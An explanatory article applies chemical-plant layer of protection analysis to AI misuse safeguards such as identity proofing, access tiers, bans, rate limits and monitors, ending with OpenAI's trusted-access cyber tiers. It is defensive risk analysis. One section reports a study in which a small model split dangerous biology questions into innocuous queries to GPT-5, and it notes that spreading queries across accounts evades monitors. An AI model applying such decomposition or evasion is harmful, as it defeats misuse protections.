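# Do access controls, identity checks and usage policies count as protection layers against AI misuse?

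## How layer of protection analysis decides which safeguards count

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, guard against misuse such as someone using a model to help build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they filter its inputs and outputs. They also set rules for people, covering who may use a model, what proof of identity users give, what users promise, and when the provider closes an account. It is hard to tell how much these rules reduce the risk of misuse, because a rule on its own stops only people who choose to follow it.

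Chemical engineers have argued for decades over a similar problem, which is how to decide whether a plant has enough safeguards. A plant that handles flammable liquid has alarms, relief valves, dikes, written procedures and trained operators. *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), the first textbook on that method, comes from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. It reports that project teams sometimes settled the question by emotional appeal, and occasionally "simply by the loudness or persistence of an individual". Several companies developed layer of protection analysis (LOPA) in the 1990s to avoid this. LOPA uses a short multiplication and strict rules about which safeguards may be included in it, and those rules exclude ordinary procedures and training.

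### The calculation

A LOPA analyst looks at one scenario at a time, meaning one cause and one consequence. The cause is the *initiating event*, and the analyst estimates how often per year it occurs. Each safeguard that meets the rules is an *independent protection layer*, or IPL. It has a *probability of failure on demand*, or PFD: the chance that it fails when the scenario calls on it. The estimate is then

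frequency of harm = initiating event frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

Suppose a control fault drives up the pressure in a vessel once in ten years. An alarm sounds, but the operator fails to shut off the feed one time in ten (PFD 0.1). If the pressure keeps rising, a relief valve should open, but it fails one time in a hundred (PFD 0.01). The vessel therefore ruptures 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times per year, or once in 10,000 years. The company compares that figure with its own limit for an accident of this severity and adds another layer if the figure is too high. A safeguard that doesn't meet the rules may still do some good, and the company can keep it, but the analyst gives it a PFD of 1, so it doesn't lower the calculated frequency.

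The result is much less precise than it looks. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) write in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* that the true value of a single factor could usually be ten times higher or lower. (William Bridges and Arthur Dowell led the writing of the 2001 textbook.) They add that the errors probably don't cancel, because the same management is responsible for all the layers and tends to let them deteriorate together. As a warning, they cite nuclear power, where licensing studies put the chance of a core meltdown at one in a million per reactor per year. They count eight meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years, or roughly one in a thousand. They write that three of the eight happened in countries that don't allow open reporting. Readers can't check those three, but the five published meltdowns alone give a rate hundreds of times higher than the studies predicted.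 They conclude that a LOPA result below 1 in 10,000 per year is "meaningless and not supportable", and the vessel above is right at that limit. They would use the method to compare designs but wouldn't trust the number itself.

The formula is also wrong when demands are frequent. Suppose a layer has a PFD of 0.01, staff test it once a year, and the process needs it ten times a year. Multiplying gives 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 accidents per year. But a broken device will meet its next demand within weeks, and accidents can't happen more often than breakdowns, so Bridges and colleagues use the breakdown rate instead, which is 2 × 0.01 ÷ 1 year = 0.02 per year. An online sign-up check also faces frequent demands, but the lower rate doesn't hold against people who probe the check until they find a way through, because it assumes that demands arrive blindly.

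### The tests a safeguard must pass

To count as a protection layer, a safeguard must at least be effective, independent and auditable. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, explains these terms in its technical note *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*. An effective safeguard prevents the scenario's harm whenever it works as designed. An independent one works regardless of what started the scenario and whether other credited layers have failed. An auditable one allows periodic checks that it still functions, that it achieves its probability of failure on demand (PFD), and that people are actually testing and maintaining it. Whether a safeguard meets these criteria depends on the scenario, so the same alarm can count against one accident but not another.

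Two layers with PFDs of 0.1 have a combined PFD of 0.01 only if their failures are independent. If both rely on the same sensor, and that sensor fails one time in ten, both layers fail together one time in ten, which is ten times as often as the analyst calculated. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Primatech's rule is to credit only one of the affected layers, and to pick the less reliable one if in doubt. Bridges and colleagues have seen companies break this rule by entering a single shutdown system, with two sensors and two valves but only one logic unit, as two separate systems because multiplying their PFDs gives a lower result.

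CCPS has a longer list. In CCPS's *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, a glossary entry, a safeguard qualifies only if its design and management give it seven core attributes:

- Independence: neither the initiating event nor the failure of another layer stops it from working.
- Functionality: it does its job in real service conditions, in every operating mode where the hazard can arise, and soon enough.
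- Integrity: its design and upkeep can deliver the risk reduction that the analyst claims for it.
- Reliability: it has a known probability of working to specification for a stated period.
- Auditability: inspectors can see records which show that design, testing and maintenance are adequate and that staff keep to them.
- Access security: locks, passwords and rules keep people from altering or disabling it, whether by accident or by attack.
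- Management of change: somebody reviews, records and approves each modification before it takes effect.

Access security and management of change matter more for a safeguard that consists of software settings and a review queue than for a plant's steel equipment, because staff can reconfigure such a safeguard in an afternoon.

### Why procedures and training get no credit

CCPS calls rules of this sort administrative controls, which it defines as procedural mechanisms for controlling, monitoring or auditing human performance. Examples include work permits and the tags that workers hang on a locked-out machine.

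In *Are Your Credits Worthy?*, Lay, Long and colleagues (2012) at OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, complain that hazard-review teams commonly list "operating procedures" and "training" as safeguards. They classify both as controls, which keep a process inside its normal range, whereas safeguards act once the process has left it. Normal operation consists of following the procedure, and the accident scenario often starts when somebody doesn't follow it. Crediting the procedure as a safeguard in that scenario assumes that it still works after it has already failed.

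Lay and colleagues also rank administrative measures last for effectiveness, behind active equipment such as valves and passive equipment such as dikes. Auditing these measures doesn't automatically make up for their weakness. The OSHA paper describes an annual audit that confirmed inspections on about 1% of a plant's process equipment.

Good procedures enter the calculation at the start, by lowering the frequency of the initiating event, but the analyst still wants a measured rate. *LOPA and Human Reliability* (Bridges, 2010) describes a site where operators used four start-up procedures 17 times in six years and made seven errors. Four of the errors could have begun a known accident, a rate of about 0.17 per procedure per year. For LOPA, the site rounded this up to 1 per year.

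A bad administrative control can also make good hardware less reliable. Many relief valves have hand-operated block valves next to them, and a closed block valve makes the relief valve useless. The usual precaution is a seal and a tag that mark the block valve as open. Bridges and colleagues report that a CCPS committee compared data from several companies and found relief valve PFDs between 0.001 and 0.02, but a chance of between 0.01 and 0.04 that a block valve was shut with its tag still on. The committee therefore set the PFD of the whole arrangement at 0.1 until the site either proves by independent audit that its error rate is below 0.005 or installs something sturdier than a tag. In the vessel example, this change raises the answer from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

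Some engineers think LOPA is too harsh on procedures. *Use of Procedural Based Controls in Layer of Protection Analysis* (2008) points to batch operations, start-ups and shutdowns, where procedures are often the only available control, and offers a checklist for deciding when a procedure can qualify as a layer. The objection has some merit, because a calculation that gives no credit to any procedure treats careful and careless procedures alike. But having no alternative to a procedure doesn't show how often it fails, and a checklist can show that a procedure is well made without establishing its probability of failure on demand (PFD).

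Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, dispute the lack of an alternative. They think a layer against human error can always be installed, and they list physical devices that enforce a rule or check that it was followed. With a captive key, a worker can't open one valve until another valve in the right position releases the key; they give it a PFD of 0.01. A swing elbow, a piece of pipe that can connect to only one line at a time, gets 0.001. A hand-held bar-code reader, which confirms that the worker visited each device in the right order, gets between 0.1 and 1, or lower if the plant's control computer checks the sequence instead of a person. For the captive key, they add the condition that only one person on the site should have access to the machine that makes the keys.

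### When a human response earns credit

LOPA does credit people for taking a specific action after something has gone wrong, as it does with the operator in the vessel example, who has a PFD of 0.1. Lay and colleagues accept an emergency procedure as a safeguard for the same reason, provided that it matches what operators really do, they can carry it out, they have been trained in it, and somebody keeps it up to date. They mention a refinery that relied on an isolation valve operators could reach only by climbing three 15-foot ladders and walking across a hot pipe.

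The person who responds can't be the person whose error started the trouble, since whatever caused the error (fatigue, bad instructions, too much work) is probably still there. Bridges extends this rule to the whole work group, including supervisors, because trust builds quickly among colleagues. A second group counts only if it shares no staff with the first, has an incentive to find and report mistakes, and leaves a record showing that it does. A sales team that vets its own customers would struggle to meet these conditions. In guidance for its engineers, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE, 2016) similarly refuses credit where the operator depends on the same sensor as the control system or has other demands on their time.

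The operator must also have enough time to respond. Engineers estimate the time from the first deviation to the accident, and the operator should normally need no more than half of it. Bridges acknowledged in 2010 that he knew of no statistical basis for this limit. Bridges and colleagues want more than ten minutes for work out in the plant and more than five for work done entirely from the control room.

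The response must also meet requirements that many companies skip. It needs a written guide with an explicit trigger, such as a pressure reading, and every operator who might be on shift, including stand-ins, needs training in it. The site has to drill the response, keep the results, and audit the whole arrangement, typically after one year and then every five years. Bridges and colleagues flatly reject some organisations' belief that a procedure and a training programme are enough to claim a failure probability of 0.1.

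In the drills they report, a supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm, mostly with little warning, and timed the response. Their table covers 12 responses at three companies, in the United States, Canada and Malaysia. Each response was drilled 5 to 12 times, and the operators failed none of the 98 drills. Average response times were about 2 to 7 minutes, and the limits were 10 to 30 minutes. Each response still gets a PFD of 0.1 and no better. The evidence is dated 2026, but 78 of the 98 drills already appear in Bridges's 2010 paper.

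There are decent reasons to hold the credit at 0.1 even after a perfect record. The card took the place of the alarm, so nobody tested whether the operator would notice the alarm. A real emergency is also more stressful than a drill. Bridges and colleagues would double the observed error rate to allow for that, but doubling has no effect when the observed rate is zero. Five drills of a single response without an error are also too few to rule out a failure rate well above one in ten. The cap is consistent with older estimates from nuclear control rooms, where operators had about a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis if they had ten minutes and 99% if they had forty.

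### Four ways to support a PFD

An analyst who enters 0.1 on a worksheet as a safeguard's probability of failure on demand needs evidence for that number. Bridges and colleagues rank four ways of supporting it, from weakest to strongest. The AI examples below only illustrate what each would mean for an identity check.

1. Expert judgement. People who know the system estimate how often it fails. A panel of security specialists might guess what share of impostors a check turns away.
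2. Generic data. The analyst borrows failure rates from other sites or from handbooks. For an identity check this could be the experience of banks.
3. Predicted values. Somebody calculates the rate from the parts, as a manufacturer does for a pressure transmitter. A vendor's laboratory results for its face-matching software would belong here.
4. Site-specific data. The operator of the safeguard records how often it fails in the place where it has to work. An AI company would test its own sign-up process and count the impostors who got through.

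Expert judgement is enough to assess a human response only in easy cases. Bridges and colleagues ask for more than expert judgement if the operator has less than 15 minutes to respond, if the instructions lack explicit criteria, if a critical response involves several people, or if nothing tells the operator whether the action worked. More than one of these conditions could easily apply to an account-review team.

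Generic data is weak because conditions differ. A relief valve lasts much longer in clean gas than in acid, and Bridges and colleagues say that a handbook figure is meaningless once a site's own tests give worse results.

For predicted values they supply a formula. It starts from 0.0008, the lowest human error rate they consider possible, and multiplies it by a practice factor and by penalties for poor working conditions. With *n* practices per operator per year, counting both drills and real alarms,

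practice factor = (250 ÷ *n*)^0.6 + 0.4 × (*n* ÷ 1000)²

Practicing once a year gives a factor of about 27 and an error rate of about 0.02, below the 0.1 limit for earning credit. But slight fatigue doubles the rate, and it triples again if the response needs coordination and the site has no standard rules for spoken communication. Bridges and colleagues regard both conditions as normal for the industry. Together they raise the rate to about 0.13, which is too high for any credit. Practicing monthly under the same conditions lowers it to about 0.03. The same written procedure can therefore qualify or fail depending on how often people rehearse it, so reading the procedure isn't enough to tell whether it qualifies.

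Site-specific data is only as reliable as the test that produces it. Lay and colleagues describe an accident at a chlorine unloading station with emergency shut-off valves. Operators tested the valves every day by pressing the button and recorded the tests as successful, but they never checked that the valves closed. Corrosion products had built up inside, and when a hose failed, the valves stayed open and a large cloud of chlorine drifted off the site.

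### The AI measures and where they enter

An AI provider's *usage policy* is its published list of forbidden uses, which binds users through the terms of service. A *know-your-customer (KYC) check*, a term from banking, establishes who a customer is and sometimes what the customer wants the service for and who owns the business. *Identity proofing* ties an account to a real person, usually through an identity document and a live photograph. An *access tier* is a level of permission that determines which models, or which relaxed safeguards, an account can use. A *trusted-access programme* gives vetted users, such as security researchers, capabilities that the provider withholds from everyone else. *Account termination*, or a ban, closes an account after the provider detects a violation.

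These safeguards aren't all equally administrative. A usage policy is only a rule. An access tier is closer to the captive key, because software refuses requests from accounts without the right permission. But people and procedures decide who gets that permission. Under the LOPA rule that a layer includes everything it depends on, the analyst has to count mistakes in those decisions too, just as an analysis of a relief valve has to include its block valve.

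A measure can enter the calculation in three places. The initiating event here is someone setting out to misuse a model. A deterrent lowers the frequency of that event by persuading some people not to try, and a usage policy can do little except deter. A measure that stops a person who is already trying can be a layer, with a PFD, if it passes the tests. A third kind of measure limits the damage afterwards. The glossary of P2SAC, Purdue University's process-safety centre, calls a barrier preventive if it acts between the initiating event and the loss, and mitigative if it acts after the loss.

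A measure that works in more than one place is easy to count twice. Suppose an identity check deters half of would-be misusers and catches some of the rest. If the analyst bases the initiating frequency on attempts at a sign-up page that demands a passport, that figure already excludes the people who were deterred, so it would be wrong to reduce it again for deterrence.

Whether a ban can count as a layer depends on its timing. A ban imposed while the user is still collecting what they need works like an operator's response to an alarm, and the analyst can ask the same questions about detection, speed and drills. Once the user has copied the answer, a ban can't be a layer in that scenario, though it may stop them from coming back for more through the same account.

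## Why an attacker who adapts changes the calculation

LOPA's fixed failure probabilities work for a relief valve because the pressure rises whether or not the valve is stuck. But someone who wants to misuse an AI model can look for the weakest way in, wait for a good moment, and try again after a rejection. Risk analysts have argued about this difference mainly in the context of terrorism, where US officials use a formula similar in form to LOPA's.

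### The dispute over fixed probabilities

The formula is

risk = probability of attack × probability that the attack succeeds × consequence

and its users call the three factors threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat plays the part of LOPA's initiating event frequency, and vulnerability that of the combined PFDs. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the factors can be correlated, which a plain product ignores, and that the numbers are subjective and ambiguous. He also thought it a mistake to put a probability on what an intelligent opponent will do without modelling how that opponent pursues a goal. He preferred a calculation in two steps: the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, and then picks a defence with those responses in mind.

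Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, used small examples to show how the product can give wrong answers. In one, the chance of success varies from day to day, so an attacker who waits for a good day succeeds more often than one who doesn't. The "probability that the attack succeeds" therefore depends on the attacker's patience as well as on the defence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an identity check lets through 5% of impostors on nine days out of ten and 55% on the tenth, when the review team is short of staff. Its average failure rate is 10%, which is the chance that an impostor arriving on a random day gets through. An impostor who knows about the tenth day can wait for it and have a 55% chance.

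In another of their examples, an attacker can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 for one plan, or to 200,000 for both. Under the simple analysis, the attacker chooses B, so the defender should spend the whole budget guarding against it. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and switches to A in the 40% of cases where it won't. Guarding against B alone then saves 540,000 lives on average, while guarding against both saves 576,000. An online sign-up page is easy to research in this way, since anyone can open it, see what it asks for, and test a doubtful document before relying on it.

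The main argument for the formula came from Ezell, Bennett and colleagues in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They were answering a National Research Council committee that had criticised the US government's bioterrorism assessment on similar grounds. They accept that terrorists adapt, so they propose estimating probabilities conditional on the present defences and estimating them again whenever those defences change. They see "no fundamental difference" between this and conditioning a probability for an engineered system. Because an analyst can hardly ever tell whether the adversary has noticed a new defence, Ezell and colleagues would present the new estimate next to the old one.

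They also point out that when analysts avoid numbers, people can read the same words as very different odds. A 1951 US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on it, meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, but the State Department had understood much lower odds. When Kent asked his co-authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

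Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't condition their estimates on knowledge that only the attacker has. This seems right, and re-estimating after each new defence doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker may have learned something while the defences stayed the same. Their examples are invented, though, so while a single one is enough to refute the claim that the formula is generally valid, they don't show how often it gives misleading results in practice.

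For access controls, the objection applies more to the number of misuse attempts than to the rate at which the controls fail. Brown and Cox think experts are bad at answering questions such as how many people will set out to misuse a model next year. It is easier to estimate how often an identity check fails against a given kind of impostor, because testers can measure it. A probability of failure on demand (PFD) obtained this way is a conditional probability in Ezell's sense. It holds for the attackers the testers imitated and the defences in place that month, and a new estimate is needed when either changes.

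### What retries do to a PFD

Suppose a check wrongly admits an impostor with probability *p* on each attempt. It stops one attempt with probability 1 − *p*. If attempts are independent, it stops all of *n* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that the impostor gets in at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Attempts | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
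| 10 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 0.26 |

If a check fails on one attempt in ten, somebody who makes ten independent attempts has about a two in three chance of getting past it. One initiating event may involve many attempts by the same person, so the probability of failure on demand (PFD) in the calculation has to cover all of them. Tests of identity checks usually give a failure rate per attempt, which is the wrong number to enter unless the provider can limit each person to one attempt. To keep the PFD at 0.1 over ten independent attempts, the check can fail on only about one attempt in a hundred.

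Attempts are rarely independent, though, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. It overstates the risk if the outcome depends on something that stays the same between attempts. Suppose 10% of impostors own a forged passport that always passes and the other 90% own one that never does. The failure rate per attempt is 0.1, and the chance that an impostor gets through in ten attempts is also 0.1, because retrying with a bad forgery doesn't help. The formula also overstates the risk if the provider learns from rejections, for instance by blocking a face or document number it has already rejected.

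Assuming that every attempt has the same chance of success is too optimistic if the attacker learns. An applicant whose rejection message mentions a blurred photograph knows what to fix. If the chance of getting in starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.05 with each attempt, the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 98%, compared with 65% if it stays at 0.1. Learning also spreads between people. Once someone sells or publishes a working method, the next person's first attempt has a much better chance than 0.1, and attempts by people who have never met are no longer independent.

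Having several routes to the same model has a similar effect. Suppose a provider's own sign-up page admits 2% of impostors and a reseller's page admits 30%. An attacker who knows both pages will use the reseller's, so the relevant rate is 30%, not the 16% average. Lowering the rate on the provider's own page to 1% would not affect that attacker.

A limit on attempts helps if it holds. With *p* = 0.1, allowing each person three attempts instead of ten lowers the chance of at least one success from 0.65 to 0.27. To enforce the limit, however, the provider has to recognise the same person returning under another name, which is part of what the check was supposed to do.

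### One PFD for several kinds of attacker

A lone novice and a state-backed team have different chances of getting past an identity check, and averaging those chances can badly mislead a defender. Brown and Cox show this with a made-up data set. In the pooled records, attacks of type A succeed 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11%, so the defender would strengthen the defences against A. The attackers know that the records mix two groups. Elite attackers succeed 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, and ordinary ones 5% with A and 10% with B. Type B works better for both groups, and looks worse in the pooled records only because the elite attackers mostly used A and the ordinary ones mostly used B. If the defender strengthens the defences against A and so pushes everyone towards B, the success rate in each group roughly doubles.

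The remedy is to do the calculation separately for each attacker class, meaning a group of misusers with similar skill, money and persistence, and then add the results. If *f* is how often per year somebody from a class sets out to misuse the model, then

frequency of getting through = *f*₁ × PFD₁ + *f*₂ × PFD₂ + …

The following figures are invented to show how the sum behaves.

| Attacker class | Campaigns per year | PFD of the check | Get through per year |
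|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novices | 90 | 0.02 | 1.8 |
| Skilled groups | 10 | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Together | 100 | 0.108 | 10.8 |

The check stops 89 campaigns out of 100, so its overall PFD is close to the 0.1 needed for credit. But skilled groups run only a tenth of the campaigns and five sixths of those that get through. Halving the check's failure rate against novices lowers the number that get through from 10.8 to 9.9. If a skilled group is also ten times as likely as a novice to turn access into serious harm, about 98% of the remaining risk comes from skilled groups, on whom the check has almost no effect.

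Pooling the two classes of attacker causes a larger error once there is a second layer. If the provider adds another safeguard with the same PFDs, 0.02 against novices and 0.9 against skilled groups, and the two fail independently within each class, squaring the pooled figure gives 100 × 0.108 × 0.108, or about 1.2 successful campaigns a year. Calculating each class separately gives 0.04 for novices and 8.1 for skilled groups, about seven times as many in total. Although the two safeguards share no component, their failures are correlated because the same people defeat both. This is the correlation between factors that Cox complained about.

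Deterrence also affects the pooled figure. Brown and Cox note that deterrence plays no part in risk assessment for safety systems but matters a good deal in security. If a stern warning makes half of the novices give up before they start, the number of attackers who get through falls from 10.8 to 9.9 a year, but the check's pooled PFD rises from 0.108 to 0.18 because the remaining attackers are more skilled on average. Anyone looking only at the pass rate would conclude that the check had got worse.

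### Saying which attacker a credit is for

In nuclear security, the *design basis threat* is a written description of the adversary that a plant's defences are meant to stop. It covers the adversary's numbers, skills, equipment and intentions, and the plant's operator designs and tests the defences against it. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), its rules have included these descriptions since 1979, and plants must defend against the described adversary "with high assurance".

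The current US text, *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), describes saboteurs as well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or die and may come in several groups through several entrances. They have silenced automatic weapons, explosives, vehicles, and help from a knowledgeable insider, who may disable alarms or join the fighting. The rule also covers cyber attacks and vehicle bombs on land and water.

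States that write their own can follow a 2021 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*. It lists 20 attributes to consider for each adversary, among them persistence, funding, planning skill and the chance of recruiting insiders. Several of its rules would carry over to access controls:

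- Analysts shouldn't drop an adversary from the list because the existing defences would stop them. The operator might later remove those defences, on the grounds that no adversary on the list called for them.
- The attributes have to form a combination that could really occur in one adversary. Taking the most extreme value of each attribute from different groups doesn't give a credible opponent.
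- Analysts need to record why they excluded an adversary, and look again if new information arrives.

For an identity check, such a statement might give a PFD of 0.1 against one person with their own computer, $1,000 and a month to spend, who makes up to ten attempts, and assume no protection against a group that buys accounts other people have verified. These numbers are again only illustrative. With a statement like this, a tester knows which attacker to imitate, and an outside reader can dispute specific assumptions. It also specifies how many retries the PFD has to cover.

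An adversary class left out of the statement still counts in the sum over classes, with a PFD of 1. The IAEA deals with this by making the state mainly responsible for adversaries above the threshold, with the operator in a supporting role. A nuclear plant can usually count on police or soldiers to stop such adversaries. An AI provider that excludes state-backed teams from its statement would have to say who, if anyone, will stop them.

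The threshold is partly a political decision. The IAEA guide lets officials adjust the description for cost, public confidence and how cautious they want to be. In the United States, a revision of the rule extended it to attacks from land, water and the internet but not from the air, as World Nuclear News reported in *NRC updates terrorism regulations*. A design basis threat can also go out of date. NEI Magazine, a nuclear trade journal, recounts that the US version of the 1990s described three attackers and one insider, who would supply information but not join the assault. It had hardly changed since the 1970s, when the conventional wisdom was that intelligence agencies would detect any larger conspiracy and that terrorists wouldn't die for their cause. The September 11 plot involved nearly 20 people who were prepared to die. An AI provider may have to revise its own statement more often,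 since a new tool for forging documents can move a novice into the skilled class within months.

### Safeguards that all depend on the account

Bans, rate limits and monitoring across sessions all act on accounts. Rate limits cap what an account can request in an hour, and monitoring looks for suspicious patterns in an account's history. These controls work as intended only if each person has one account. A person with twenty accounts can lose one to a ban and carry on, stay under the rate limit on each, and spread a suspicious pattern so thinly that no single history contains it. Multiple accounts can therefore defeat all three controls at once, which is a common-cause failure.

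Monitoring across sessions matters because an attacker can split a forbidden task into harmless-looking questions. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested this method on 50 multiple-choice biology questions, written so that well-guarded models tend to refuse them and weak models get them wrong. A small, unguarded model broke each question into parts, asked a strong model about them in up to twelve queries, and assembled an answer. When asked directly, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered about 1% of the questions correctly. The best version of the splitting method raised this to 51%. Some of those answers will have been lucky guesses, but other ways of tricking GPT-5 reached at most 19%.

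The researchers then tested a monitor that keeps up to 30 of a user's most suspicious prompts and judges them together. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For one classifier, the score rose from 0.71 when it judged single prompts to 0.86 when it judged each user's saved prompts together. For another, already trained on this kind of attack, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Attackers who mixed in many innocent questions still caused a lot of false alarms.

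These gains depend on the provider being able to trace all of a person's queries to a "stable account/identifier", an assumption Brown and colleagues state explicitly. They acknowledge that attackers may evade the defence by using several accounts. Their simulated users each had one history, so the experiment measures how much monitoring helps when the provider can already link a person's queries. If somebody sends the twelve queries from twelve accounts, each account's history contains one innocuous question, and the monitor's performance falls back towards the single-prompt figure.

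Suppose an analyst gives the ban, the rate limit and the monitor a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 each and multiplies them to get 0.001. If one in five misusers can obtain as many accounts as they like, and doing so defeats all three layers, the combined PFD is at least 0.2. That is 200 times the analyst's figure, and a better monitor would hardly change it.

Control engineers have worked out the mathematics of a similar problem. LOPA treats a plant's control system and its emergency shutdown system as independent because they have separate sensors, valves and power supplies. But in many plants a data link connects the two, and Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020), in *Cyber LOPA*, point out that a hacker who has broken into one can use the link to reach the other. Let *c* and *s* be the chances of breaking into the control system and the shutdown system directly, *x* the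 chance of crossing from control to shutdown, and *y* the chance of crossing the other way. The chance that both fall is

*c*(*s* + *x*) + *sy* − *cs*(*x* + *y*)

With no link, *x* and *y* are zero and the expression reduces to *cs*, the ordinary LOPA product. For a test reactor control system at Qatar University, Tantawy and colleagues estimated *c* at 0.033 and *y* at 0.28. If we assume for this example that *s* is 0.01 and that the link is equally easy to cross in both directions, the chance of losing both systems is about 0.012. The product *cs* is 0.00033, which is too low by a factor of 37.

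Tantawy and colleagues also derive that once the chance of a successful attack passes a certain value, no improvement in the reliability of the shutdown hardware can bring the plant within its risk target. Researchers have agreed data on how often equipment fails but not on how often attacks succeed, so the team combined a public database of software flaws with their own attempts to break in. They offer the results as an illustration, but the structure of the formula doesn't depend on the values they used.

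For AI accounts, the obvious fix is identity proofing, which would link a person's accounts so that a ban on one could apply to the rest. This makes the ban, the rate limit and the monitor more useful, but it also makes all three depend on the identity check. Under Primatech's rule for common-cause failures, an analyst then can't credit all four as separate layers. Filters that examine each request on its own don't depend on the identity check, because they work the same way on a new account as on an old one. They lose that independence if a trusted-access programme relaxes them for vetted users, since anyone who steals or borrows a vetted account gets past both the identity check and the filters.

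## What the providers' access programmes require

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run trusted-access programmes and publish help pages, application forms and contract terms for them. These documents show which steps an applicant goes through, what each step depends on, and whether software enforces it or it rests only on a promise. That can be enough to refuse a step credit as a protection layer. For example, a rule against lending out an account is only an administrative control if nothing enforces it. But the documents can't supply a probability of failure on demand (PFD), because a description of an ID check doesn't show how many impostors pass it.

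An access programme has to establish whether a real person is behind an account, whether the person logging in is the one who passed the check, and whether that person wants the model for a legitimate purpose. Companies have decent technical tools for checking documents and logins, but their judgement of purpose depends much more on what applicants tell them.

### How OpenAI's scheme grew

OpenAI began checking the identity of organisations that use its API, the interface through which other software calls a model, in April 2025. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), an organisation that wanted the advanced models had to present a government ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, analysts at the research firm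 Forrester guessed that OpenAI wanted to protect its models from theft and enforce its rate limits better, as well as prevent misuse.

In *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI now allows each person to verify only one account or organisation, a tighter rule than before, and warns that further attempts may lead to a block. This helps make bans and rate limits effective, but the limit applies per identity document, so somebody with five willing friends can still get five accounts verified. The applicant needs the original physical document and, if OpenAI asks, a selfie. A business may also have to give a registration or tax number, which OpenAI can compare with official records.

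In February 2026 OpenAI added a scheme for security work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find vulnerabilities in code may come from someone who wants to repair it or from someone who wants to break in. Because the wording doesn't show which, OpenAI decided to look at who was asking. Two months later, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI also added higher tiers with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less security work.

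OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak Access and divides it into two tiers, Blue and Red. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and OpenAI asks them to go through these steps:

1. The applicant pays for an eligible plan.
2. They switch on Advanced Account Security, which requires two secure ways of signing in. At least one must be a physical security key certified under FIDO2, a standard for login without passwords, and nobody must be able to copy the secret stored on it. When the applicant registers the key, it has to supply *attestation*, meaning signed information about its model that OpenAI verifies. A passkey saved on a phone doesn't qualify.
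3. Only then can they start the identity check, which runs through an outside company, Persona. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, it includes a government ID and extra signals such as the health of the applicant's device.
4. OpenAI reviews the application, including the intended use, and may refuse it.
5. Where the product has a Daybreak switch, the approved user turns it on before making a request. It is off by default.

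OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a different route for organisations. An organisation fills in a form, Persona checks the business, and OpenAI decides which tier it gets. The organisation's administrators then enable Daybreak for particular staff roles or for a named project in its API account. Red is for organisations, with a few exceptions, and they must use single sign-on, so staff log in through their employer's system. GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most capable cyber model, needs a separate approval on top of Red. By default, OpenAI also accepts API requests for this model only from network addresses on an approved list.

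The tiers limit the damage from a mistaken approval. OpenAI reduces refusals for Blue users on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user works under a Red approval. An impostor who passes the individual check therefore still faces those safeguards on the newest model.

Rules of this kind change quickly. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch* gave 1 June 2026 as the start of mandatory phishing-resistant login, a kind that a fake website can't capture. Biometric Update gave 1 September as the start of the stricter hardware-key rule, as did *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members*, from the key manufacturer Yubico. OpenAI's later help page replaces that date with 1 October for existing individual members, so a tester who examined the programme in September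 could have found members who had no hardware key and were breaking no rule.

### What software enforces and what members promise

| Requirement in Daybreak | Who has to meet it | What backs it |
|---|---|---|
| Government ID | Individuals, and the person applying for an organisation | Persona's check |
| Business registration | Organisations | Persona's check and OpenAI's review |
| Paid plan and hardware key | Individuals | Account check; access can end if either lapses |
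| Enabled role or API project | Organisations | Software |
| Listed network address | API users of GPT-6 Cyber | Software |
| Honest description of the work | Everyone | Declaration, which OpenAI reviews |
| Testing only systems one has permission to test | Everyone | Declaration |
| No sharing or resale of access | Everyone | Contract |

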